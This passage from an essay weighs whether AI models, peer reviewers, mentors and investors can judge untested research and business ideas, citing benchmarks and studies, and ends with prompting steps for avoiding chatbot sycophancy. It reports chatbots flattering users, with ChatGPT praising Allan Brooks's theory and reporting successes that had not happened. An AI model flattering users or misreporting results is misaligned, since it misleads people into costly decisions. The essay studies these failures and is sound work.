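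The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got 14% to 26% of the questions right. Experts answering questions in their own specialities got about 20% right. Two in five questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing on those alone would score roughly 10 to 13% overall. Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised their scores by about 3 percentage points, but background the models wrote themselves usually lowered their scores.

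The experts and the models rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts' ratings matched their accuracy much better than the models' did. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy.

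Models did better on questions that the experts rated as predictable, but the models' own ratings did not identify those questions. It is therefore useful to hear from an expert that nobody can know the result without doing the experiment. If a model expresses the same confidence in every prediction, the user has to find out which ones to trust.

Most of the questions must have been hard to predict. If experts had been right on 80% of the predictable questions and 5% of the others, their 20% average would mean that only one question in five was predictable. The questions were also about experiments that professional scientists had thought worth running. A claim that contradicts well-tested physics, such as Jacob Irwin's faster-than-light drive, would probably be among the predictable cases. So the experts' low average does not mean that a physicist who rejects such a claim is guessing.

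### Choosing experiments when the results come back

A model that predicts badly can still do good research if it can see the results of its experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed an experiment, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, programmed it, ran it and reported the result. The first model then designed the next experiment, and the process repeated until it had used 40 hours on one specialised AI chip or five days had passed.

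The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same assistant and the same limits but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people tried each problem, and the best human attempt on each became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, which means it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems and the results varied greatly between them. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was 0.07 times as efficient as the human standard.

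This is consistent with the poor predictions in *SciPredict*, because a model in *TasteVal* could propose a bad experiment, see the low score and try something else, while a model in *SciPredict* had one chance to predict the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that could be scored accurately and quickly, usually in under ten minutes. A biologist who waits six weeks for a cell culture, or a physicist who waits a year for telescope time, gets far fewer chances to correct a wrong guess.

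The team tested how much the scores mattered by withholding them on four problems. Claude Opus 5.0 could still run experiments but had to judge its own progress. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54 times. The efficiency of the much weaker Claude Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The human experts never tried the version without scores, so they might have done worse too.

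Models still had difficulty predicting the score of the next experiment, even when they knew the earlier scores. The researchers compared models' predictions for 1,173 experiments with the simple guess that the score would stay the same. Some of that guess's error came from random variation between runs, which no prediction could remove. The best models removed about half of the rest. Models' predictions had improved slowly since 2024, much more slowly than their efficiency at choosing experiments.

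The transcripts showed a weakness in how models interpret results. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment. Someone who relies on a model that rarely repeats experiments may mistake a lucky result for a discovery.

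### How well peer reviewers agree

Peer reviewers often disagree, even though they judge completed work, which ought to be easier than judging an idea. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another large AI conference, had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed even more often, because NeurIPS rejects most papers, but whether a paper is accepted still depends a good deal on who reviews it.

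In some tests, models agree with human reviewers about as well as the humans agree with each other. *PRAIB* (2026) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.34 on ICLR papers and 0.24 on NeurIPS papers, while GPT-5's agreement with them was 0.36 and 0.26. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three models reviewed 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the average human score more closely than another human reviewer did (0.882 compared with 0.835, where 1 is an exact match), while GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) matched it less closely.

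A reviewer can look more discerning than it is by giving scores close to the average. If most papers get similar scores, a reviewer who gave every paper the typical score would rarely be far off, but could not tell a good paper from a bad one. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) suggests that AI models do something similar. On 300 papers from ICLR 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used a narrower part of the scale than people did. Human reviewers rated the papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters, and none of the models reproduced that difference.

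Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found much weaker agreement. Their AI reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.15 with human scores, compared with 0.49 with each other. GPT-5.1 gave papers 7.3 on average and a Claude model gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found that GPT-5 also scored papers higher than people did, averaging 6.8 on ICLR papers that people had given 4.3. A 7 from such a reviewer is therefore an ordinary score. These studies probably disagree because they used different instructions, measures and models.

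Baumann and colleagues also had a language model read AI reviews of papers and then rewrite the papers without adding new research. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points. A person who polishes a theory with a chatbot and then asks for a new score may see the score rise for the same reason.

### Reviews and later success

Reviewers' scores predict whether a conference accepts a paper. Baumann and colleagues examined 8,015 papers from ICLR 2026 that had both human and AI-written reviews. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reached 71% in *Style over Substance?*. But the comparison favors the human scores, because the people who accept or reject papers read the human reviews before deciding. It also gives little evidence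 about which papers turn out to be right or useful.

Citations are a more independent measure, though a flawed one, since people also cite papers that are fashionable or wrong. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between human reviewers' ratings of accepted AI papers and the papers' later citations. A model trained to recognise influential work reached 0.427. The reviewers did poorly partly because their low scores had already removed many of the weakest papers from the sample.

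Authors may know more about their own work than reviewers do. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions to ICML 2023, another AI conference. The papers they ranked highest later received twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest, and the rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been their authors' first choice. But these researchers had to compare their papers with each other, which someone with a single favorite theory never has to do, so the result does not mean that people can trust their own enthusiasm.

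### Where a model can stand in for an expert

Models come closest to replacing expert reviewers at finding errors in written papers. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours checking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could also read the papers' data and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and presented with enough evidence.

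GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of all three, and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The other two models did about as well as the best human. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the researchers told them to make at most five points and to back each with quotations. About a quarter of the models' points were ones no human reviewer had raised.

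Asking several models adds less than asking several people. Different models raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different human reviewers. The models also shared weaknesses the humans did not have. They misunderstood the conventions of particular specialities, lost track of material spread across long papers and several files, and overstated minor faults.

The AAAI conference tried AI reviews on all 22,977 submissions to its main track in 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and reviewers preferred them to human reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions. They also said the AI misread some equations and tables and had trouble judging which problems mattered most. OpenAI had donated the use of its models, but the complaint about importance agrees with what Kim and colleagues found.

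Models can also help rank ideas, mainly in AI research and mainly after special training. A trained system that picks the better of two ideas three times in four can save a laboratory months of work by putting the more promising candidates first, and the experiments will expose many of its mistakes. There is no comparable evidence for an ordinary chatbot's ranking of theories in physics or biology, and evidence about business ideas has to come from separate studies.

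A model cannot yet replace an expert in judging a single untested idea. The expert may be no better at predicting the outcome, but the experts in *SciPredict* could identify which outcomes they were able to predict, and the models could not. An expert's objection that an idea conflicts with established results is a strong reason to drop the idea or to find the error in the objection. If the expert says that the outcome can't be predicted, a confident answer from a model tested so far does not settle the question, and someone has to run the experiment.

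## Can a model or an investor tell which business idea will work?

### Inventors who paid for a verdict

From 1976 to 2000, the Inventor's Assistance Program in Waterloo, Ontario, judged more than 13,000 ideas for new products. An inventor paid a fee (about US$185 in 1995), filled out a questionnaire and sent in any sketches, test reports or patent applications. An analyst, usually an engineer, compared the idea with similar ones from a library of past reviews and rated it on 37 points, such as likely profit and technical risk. The analyst and colleagues then agreed on an overall grade. Each review took five to seven hours of work. Analysts avoided personal contact with the inventors, so they had less reason to be polite than a friend would.

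*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) compared the grades of 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993 with their outcomes. It counted an idea as a success if the inventor ever sold any of the product. Even by this low standard, only 60 ideas (11%) succeeded.

| Grade and advice | Ideas | Reached the market | Median return of those that did |
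|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop it | 28 | 71% | +26% (A and B together) |
| B: may go ahead, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | +26% (A and B together) |
| C: go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | −13.2% |
| D: doubtful, further work not recommended | 341 | 4% | −28.5% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | not calculated |

The analysts gave one of the three encouraging grades to 45 of the 60 successes (75%) and to 103 of the 499 failures (21%). Successes were therefore about 3.6 times as likely as failures to be encouraged (the likelihood ratio), so the encouragement was useful evidence. For an A alone the ratio was about 21, but that figure is based on only 28 ideas. Because failures were so much more common than successes, 70% of the ideas that the analysts encouraged still never sold anything.

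The analysts' later grades were less informative. Among 465 ideas from 1994 to 2001, they gave a D to 83% and an A to only two, neither of which reached the market. The published percentages imply that encouraging grades went to 14 of the 40 successes and 62 of the 425 failures, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. But the share of correct verdicts rose slightly, from 79% to 81%. An analyst who rejected every idea would have been right 91% of the time in those years without identifying a single success. The same caution applies to Astebro and Elhedhli's *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, which reports that separate counts of an idea's good and bad points correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes.

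The analysts were better at ranking ideas than at judging how likely each was to succeed. They gave grades rather than percentages, so Åstebro and Koehler used a statistical model to convert their judgements into probabilities, which were too high. Åstebro and Koehler think the analysts compared each idea with one or a few similar cases and paid too little attention to the base rate, which is how often new products succeed. Nobody told the analysts this rate until 1997, although the senior analyst had guessed that it was below 10%.

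### Inventors who were told to stop

Many inventors carried on after the program advised them to give up. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) reports that 29% kept spending money on the idea and 51% kept spending time on it. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Past spending also mattered, and someone who had already put in $10,000 typically put in another $10,000. The average inventor in Åstebro and Koehler's study had spent 6,625 Canadian dollars before asking for the evaluation.

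Inventors who kept working on ideas graded D or E gained very little. Of the 411 such ideas in the table above, 15 made a sale. If about half of the inventors kept working, and all 15 ideas came from that half, roughly 7% of those who persisted reached the market. Half of the D-rated products that reached the market returned −28.5% or worse. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014), a review of research on why people start businesses, reports that the extra effort produced little to no value in follow-up data on a sample of 820 inventors.

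About three in ten of these inventors kept spending after they had paid for an opinion and received a well-founded no, and they had no chatbot encouraging them. Some people who lose money after a chatbot praises their plan would therefore probably have ignored criticism too. The other 71% of inventors stopped spending, but the study had no group of similar inventors who got no advice, so we can't tell how many stopped because of the verdict.

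In *The Return to Independent Invention*, Astebro (2003) examined 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Six of those 75 returned more than 1,400%, but 60% lost money, so about 30 of the original 1,091, fewer than 3%, reached the market without making a loss. An investor who had put money into all the inventions would still have earned an average return of 11.4%, mostly because of a few large winners, while the typical inventor, who had one idea, earned nothing.

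### Mentors at MIT

A bad grade can be self-fulfilling if the inventor gives up because of it. Åstebro and Koehler cite an estimate that this effect was small in the Canadian program. A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology largely avoids the problem because the founders never learned how their ideas were rated.

MIT's Venture Mentoring Service gives free advice to people at the university who want to start a company. When a venture joins, a staff member writes a short, neutral summary of it, and more than 100 experienced founders and executives read it and say whether they want to work with the venture. They volunteer for fewer than 5% of the ventures they read about. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, used these choices as ratings and checked what became of 537 ventures that 251 mentors had assessed.

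The ratings predicted success, but only weakly. An earlier version of the study, *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (2015), covered 652 ventures, of which 22.4% reached regular sales. A venture that attracted one standard deviation more interest than another (a typical difference between ventures) was 3.8 percentage points more likely to reach that stage. So if an average venture had a 22% chance, one that the mentors clearly liked had about 26%.

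The mentors could tell better ventures from worse ones only in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, not in consumer products, consumer websites and apps, or business software. A possible reason is that a written summary can show how a medical device works but not whether people will enjoy using an app. The man with the plants is selling a simple service to offices, and nothing in the study suggests that mentors could tell from his plan whether it would work.

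Specialist knowledge did not explain the mentors' success either. In the 2015 version, much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. The researchers warn against concluding that expertise makes an individual worse at predicting. They think the accuracy came from combining the opinions of many different people. For a founder, this means one mentor's enthusiasm is weaker evidence than the study's averages suggest.

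### Picking winners when winners are rare

Professional investors look for companies that can grow enormously, which is rarer than achieving regular sales. They need a few such companies because most of their investments return little. Åstebro, Herz and colleagues cite data on American startups backed by venture capital (money from funds that buy shares in young companies). The founders' shares ended up worth nothing in almost three-quarters of these startups, yet the average value was $5.8 million.

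*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict which founders will succeed. By its definition of success, the success rate for the market as a whole is 1.9%. The choices of Y Combinator, a well-known American startup program, succeeded 1.7 times as often (about 3.2%), and those of leading venture capital firms 2.9 times as often (about 5.5%). Some of the difference may come from the money, advice and introductions these investors give the companies, rather than from foresight.

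To illustrate such a record, suppose that 20 of 1,000 ventures (2%) will succeed greatly. A judge picks 100 of the ventures, and six of those picks (6%) are among the 20.

| Illustrative figures | Ventures | Great successes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| The judge's picks | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| The rest | 900 | 14 | 1.6% |

The judge's selection roughly tripled the odds of a great success (the likelihood ratio is about 3.1), but 94 of his 100 picks still did not become one. Some of those 94 may be decent small businesses. He also missed 14 of the 20 great successes.

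This can be an excellent record for an investor. If he buys stakes in 100 of the judge's picks at £10,000 each, and the six hits pay £250,000 each while the rest pay nothing, he spends £1 million and gets back £1.5 million. But a founder owns only one of those companies. He has a 94% chance of getting nothing, and he has probably put in several years as well as his money. An investor's decision to back a company may therefore be a poor reason for the founder to quit his job, even if it is a sensible bet for the investor.

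### When a model already knows the answer

Testing a model on old business plans can make it seem better at predicting success than it is, because its training data includes a lot about what happened to companies that became famous or went spectacularly bankrupt. Given the original plan of a well-known company, the model may praise the plan because it recognises the company. Researchers call this training-data leakage.

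Chen and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by removing identifying details from their 9,000 founder profiles. They then tried to identify the founders and found that the risk of identification had fallen by more than 90%. However, a model could still recognise a founder from an unusual career.

Other researchers compare a model's opinions with those of experts. This requires no data on outcomes, but it measures agreement rather than whether the model can tell which ideas will work. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites earlier work that found a 52% correlation between models' and venture capitalists' assessments of startup pitches, but notes that both could share the same biases. If the MIT mentors can't tell good consumer apps from bad ones, a model that agreed with them perfectly couldn't either.

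### Thirty live Kickstarter projects

Csaszar and colleagues asked 19 models to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products that don't exist yet. All 30 projects had launched after the models' training ended. The models made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, and the researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

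The researchers gave each model anonymous summaries of about 500 words, two at a time, and had it predict which project would raise more money. They tested all 435 possible pairs twice, with the order swapped. They also recruited 346 managers online to compare three pairs each, and asked three investors with business-school training to rank all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without AI.

| Judge | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
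|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | about 52% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |

This is the strongest evidence that a model can predict which business ideas people will pay for. Most of the GPT-5 models also did well, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.71. Combining predictions from several models, or from models and people, did no better than the best model alone. Choosing a good model in advance would have been hard, because the Claude models came near the bottom of the group despite doing well on most common tests, and one small open model, Gemma-3-4b, beat a much larger version of the same model.

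With only 30 projects, the results are uncertain. The gap between Gemini and the managers is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the evidence for a gap between Gemini and the best investor is weaker (p = 0.063). Gemini's lead also comes partly from picking the best of 19 models after their results were known, although the investor was also the best of three. The managers were paid $7.50 with a small chance of a bonus, so they had little reason to try very hard.

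The test also differs from what people ask of chatbots. It measured whether projects raised money on Kickstarter, not whether they made a profit, and a product can attract thousands of buyers and then cost too much to make. Every project had already launched and finished its campaign, while the man with the plants has only a paragraph. Most importantly, the models compared two strangers' projects from neutral summaries, so there was no hopeful owner to flatter. As with the pairs of research ideas, the better of two projects may still fail.

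### Simulated customers

A founder can ask a model to answer as customers would, rather than give its own opinion. Some researchers build "digital twins" by giving a model a description of a real person, based on that person's survey answers, and having it predict how the person would answer new questions. The best-known collection, Twin-2K-500 by Toubia and colleagues, covers 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions in four rounds. The basic twins in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) use OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which predicts each answer from a written profile of the person that leaves that answer out.

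How should anyone score such a twin? *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compared twins from this collection with their human counterparts in 19 studies planned in advance, uses two measures. Accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ range of the scale)

The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

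A twin can score well on accuracy even if it contains no information about the person it simulates. Suppose that four office managers rate their interest in renting plants from 1 to 5, and answer 2, 3, 3 and 4. If their twins all answer 3, the average error is half a point on a scale that spans 4 points, which gives an accuracy of 87.5%. But a salesman can't use these twins to tell the keen manager from the indifferent one, which is the distinction he most needs to make. A company that advertises its simulated customers as "87% accurate" may be selling twins like these.

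Models that rate products directly have a similar weakness. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) compared model ratings with real surveys of how likely people were to buy. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.72 when it was given a product description and about 0.65 when it was given a picture. For an older Gemini model given descriptions, the correlation was about 0.55. The ratings therefore partly reflected which products people preferred. But with pictures, GPT-4o's average rating was close to 3 whatever the product, with a standard deviation of 0.16 or less, so a founder who saw only his own product's score would learn almost nothing. The paper's remedy is to have the model answer in words, then convert the answer into a rating by comparing its meaning with that of sample answers.

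### Predicting A/B tests

People can say they would buy something without ever buying it, so predicting what customers do is a stricter test of a model than predicting what they say. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and counts how many people in each group buy or sign up. Large companies run hundreds of these tests a year, so researchers have many outcomes to compare with models' predictions.

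Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gave Gemini 3 Flash screenshots from 330 real tests and asked which version had won. The model scored 0.141 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each version won half the time, that score would mean picking the winner in about 57% of tests. This may overstate the model's ability, because in 44% of the tests in the main collection the difference between versions was small enough to be luck, and the model agreed more with those doubtful results than with the reliable ones. On the reliable results alone, it scored 0.108, which was not clearly better than guessing.

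Dooskin's explanation is that the model's predictions reflected the same beliefs about good web pages that the people who compiled the collection held. Where the data were unclear, the compilers may have recorded the version that fit those beliefs as the winner, so the model's prediction matched their record. Similarly, a founder who asks a chatbot whether customers will like his page could get back the accepted wisdom about web design, which he may have already followed when making the page.

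The work comes from Squoosh, a company whose staff developed and tested the system. Their admission that the model mostly failed is therefore more believable than their claim that it is useful if it can decline to answer when unsure. That claim needs an outside check. *AgentA/B* (2025) seems more encouraging. Its simulated shoppers clicked through real web pages and favored the same version as people had in a large A/B test. But this was a single comparison, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of getting the direction right.

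Models may have done so much better on Kickstarter because the differences there were larger. The projects were entirely different products, and the amounts they raised differed by orders of magnitude. Two versions of one page often differ in a headline or the position of a button, and the effect on sales may be tiny. A model may be able to predict that a popular gadget will outsell an obscure one, but not which of two prices will bring in more money. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models.

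*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out when simulated answers can replace real ones. The researchers, who work at Spotify, consider it unrealistic to assume that models respond as people do. They treat a model's answer as a surrogate, much as doctors can use blood pressure to estimate the risk of a stroke because they have measured how the two relate in real patients. A company must likewise collect both simulated and human responses and learn how they relate before relying on the simulated ones. Asking the model several times and averaging the answers reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove the need for human responses.

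Spotify can do this because it has millions of listeners and years of past tests, but the man with the plants has no customers yet. If he asks a chatbot to play ten office managers and eight agree to pay £90 a month, he can't tell how many real contracts to expect. He would need answers from real office managers to work that out, and with enough of those he would have little need for the simulated ones.

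## How should you ask a chatbot about your idea?

Allan Brooks asked Gemini about his theory twice and got opposite answers. The first time, Milton reports, it replied that if the theory were viable, his mind would be working at a level "almost unprecedented in human history". By 24 May Brooks had realised that his questions had been leading, so he opened a new chat. He asked Gemini to suppose he had created a mathematical framework that let ChatGPT solve complex knapsack problems with record efficiency, and to say how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the odds he had made such a discovery were "approaching 0%".

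Several things had changed at once. The first reply was conditional and didn't estimate whether the theory was right, while the second question asked for an estimate. Calling the theory hypothetical also made it less obvious that it was Brooks's own, though the version he typed may still have identified him as its author. And the new chat contained none of his earlier messages. According to an excerpt from the New York Times article in Longreads, this last change made the difference because Gemini received the whole fantastic scenario in the first message instead of piece by piece. That can't be the full explanation, since Gemini had taken no part in the long ChatGPT conversation when it first flattered him.

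Gemini may also have got the second answer right without assessing the theory. Almost every such claim from an amateur is false, so a chatbot that answered "approaching 0%" to all of them would rarely be wrong. But that answer gave him the base rate, which ChatGPT had not done in more than two weeks.

The procedure below makes the same changes deliberately and then asks for things the user can check:

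1. Open a new session with memory switched off.
2. Present the idea as someone else's.
3. Ask a question instead of stating a belief.
4. Ask for the closest existing work and why it failed.
5. Ask which single observation would sink the idea.
6. Ask for a test, not a verdict.

Experiments support the first three steps. Those experiments used personal advice, factual questions and everyday decisions, though, not business plans or new theories. The other three steps are based mostly on reasoning.

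### A new session without memory

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without this history, and measured how often the replies were overly agreeable. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user, raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test.

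Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after an invented conversation that had nothing to do with the user, so clearing the memory but continuing an old chat may not be enough to prevent this. A new chat also loses useful facts, so the man with the plants should include his price, his costs and the number of nearby offices in his first message.

### Taking yourself out of the question

Presenting an idea as someone else's helps less than you might expect. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. They agreed less when the prompt said "they believe" instead of "I believe". Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert hardly mattered.

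A chatbot's answer can also depend on whose idea you say it is. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions. Attributing a wrong answer to an expert lowered the models' accuracy by 16 percentage points. The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut accuracy from 57% to 28%. Some of that drop may come from the second "we", which could lead a model to continue the user's story instead of answering the question. Still, someone who has spent weeks developing a theory with a chatbot will easily slip into writing "our theory".

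The safest wording is "someone plans to", with no credentials. Even this isn't neutral, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which model judges preferred text labeled as an expert's to text by an ordinary person, and ranked text of unknown origin last. The paper is about scoring texts, so the effect on a question about a plan may differ.

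Asking a question instead of stating a claim makes a larger difference. For *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions and turned each into statements of the same claim, some plain and some beginning with words such as "I am convinced that". Two models scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy. Replies to questions showed almost none, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Replies were also more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain.

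The team then tried four remedies on the statements. The figures come from their statistical model, so they can be used to rank the remedies but not converted directly into points on the scoring scale.

| Remedy | Fall in estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Change "I" to "the user" | 0.23 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| Have the model rewrite the statement as a question, then answer it | 0.97 |
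| Have a separate model rewrite it, and pass on only the question | 1.68 |

To copy the best remedy, a user can ask a chatbot to turn the pitch into a neutral question, then paste only that question into a new session.

This result is partly due to the scoring, because a question states no opinion for the reply to agree with. The experiment also did not measure whether the replies became more accurate. *Check My Work?* (2025) measured accuracy in a simulated classroom and found that five models were much less likely to give the right answer to students who had mentioned a wrong one.

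Stating a preference makes a chatbot more likely to agree with it, even if the message is phrased as a question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the models. Sounding unsure did not help, since agreement was about 27 points higher for "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than for the same sentence ending in "right?" Part of that gap may be because "maybe" makes the claim weaker and easier to accept.

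Parikh also found that the kind of question matters. The answer to "Should I go with Luna?" was yes 71% of the time, and since he asked about both names in turn, both must often have got a yes. The figure was 31% when he named both options and asked whether one was better. "Should I start this business?" resembles the first kind of question. Asking whether the man would do better renting plants or selling them is closer to the second, and makes it harder to answer yes to everything.

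It's best to leave out emotional details. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models the same situations with different opening lines, and found that requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models side with the user. The man could leave out his years of dreaming about his own business, since they don't affect whether offices will pay.

The user's facts should stay in the prompt, even when they favor the plan, because they can correct the model's mistakes. In tests by Seo and colleagues, models that were wrong on their own adopted the right answer about 53% of the time when the user suggested it.

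### Asking for something you can check

Asking a chatbot whether a plan is good gets you only an opinion, even if the question is neutral. If you ask who has tried the idea before, what observation would show that it fails, and how to test it, you can check the answers against evidence. Excessive praise is also rare on questions with checkable answers, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found with exam questions. However, nobody seems to have tested these three requests on business plans or theories.

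Asking for the closest existing work helps the user estimate how often similar ideas succeed, because an idea that seems new to him has often been tried or studied before. He has to confirm that each example exists, since a chatbot can invent companies and papers. He should also ask about successes, because a chatbot asked only for failures can find some for almost any idea. The useful part is the reason for each failure. If three plant-rental firms closed because their drivers spent too long in traffic, the man can check whether his route has the same problem.

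You can then ask the chatbot what observation would show that the idea fails. People missed this kind of observation in the 2-4-6 puzzle when they tried only triples that fit their guess. For the plant business, a good answer would concern the time per visit. Suppose he visits each office weekly and a driver with a van costs £25 an hour. If a visit takes 50 minutes including travel, the driver and van cost about £90 a month per office, which is his entire fee, before he buys any plants. He can time a visit with a stopwatch.

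His message should end by asking for a test. In full, it might read: "Someone plans to rent plants to small offices for £90 a month, including delivery and weekly watering. What are the closest existing businesses, and why did some succeed and others close? Which single observation would show that the plan cannot work? What is the cheapest test that could reveal it, and what result should count as failure?" The failure result the chatbot suggests becomes his pre-set threshold once he has checked that it is strict enough. He should run the test himself, since ChatGPT reported successes to Brooks that had not happened.

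### Measuring your chatbot's likelihood ratio

None of these experiments gives the likelihood ratio of a chatbot's approval. Users can estimate it for their own chatbot and wording by asking about ideas whose outcomes they already know.

He collects ten failed ideas and ten successful ones, all similar to his own. For the plant business, they could be small local services that closed or survived. The failures should have looked plausible at the start, because otherwise a chatbot that rejects only absurd plans will seem more discerning than it is. Each description should include only what the owner knew before starting, with no names or hints about the outcome. The descriptions should also be about the same length. Ideally a friend writes them, since someone who knows why a business failed may describe its weak point too clearly. Obscure or recent examples are best because the chatbot is less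 likely to have seen their outcomes in its training data.

The user then shuffles the twenty descriptions and submits each in a new session, wording the request the same way each time. He asks for a rating from 1 to 10 and a yes or no on whether to go ahead, so that he does not have to interpret a vague reply. Afterwards he can ask the chatbot to name the business in each description, and replace any description whose business it names correctly.

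Suppose it approves nine of the ten successes and eight of the ten failures:

likelihood ratio of approval = (9/10) ÷ (8/10) ≈ 1.1

This estimate is rough because it comes from so few ideas. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.6, so approval might be mildly useful, useless or slightly misleading. Criticism is even harder to judge because only three replies were critical. Its ratio is (1/10) ÷ (2/10) = 0.5, with an interval from about 0.05 to 4.7.

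If one comparable idea in ten succeeds, the interval implies that an approved idea has an 8% to 15% chance of success. Twenty ideas are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but enough to suggest that this chatbot's approval can't make an unlikely idea likely to succeed. Half of the twenty ideas worked, a much higher share than in real life, but this doesn't distort the ratio because he counts approvals separately among successes and failures.

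| Invented results | Ratio for approval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 9 of 10 successes, 8 of 10 failures | 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Approves 90 of 100 successes, 80 of 100 failures | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Approves 9 of 10 successes, 2 of 10 failures | 4.5 | 1.3 to 16 |

The ratings contain more information than the approvals. Ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. The user can count the pairs in which the success got the higher rating, counting each tie as half. A chatbot that rated at random would usually score between 24 and 76, so a score in that range is weak evidence that the chatbot can tell successes from failures. The user can also see from the ratings what score is typical for this chatbot.

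### Harsh prompts, second chatbots and repeated questions

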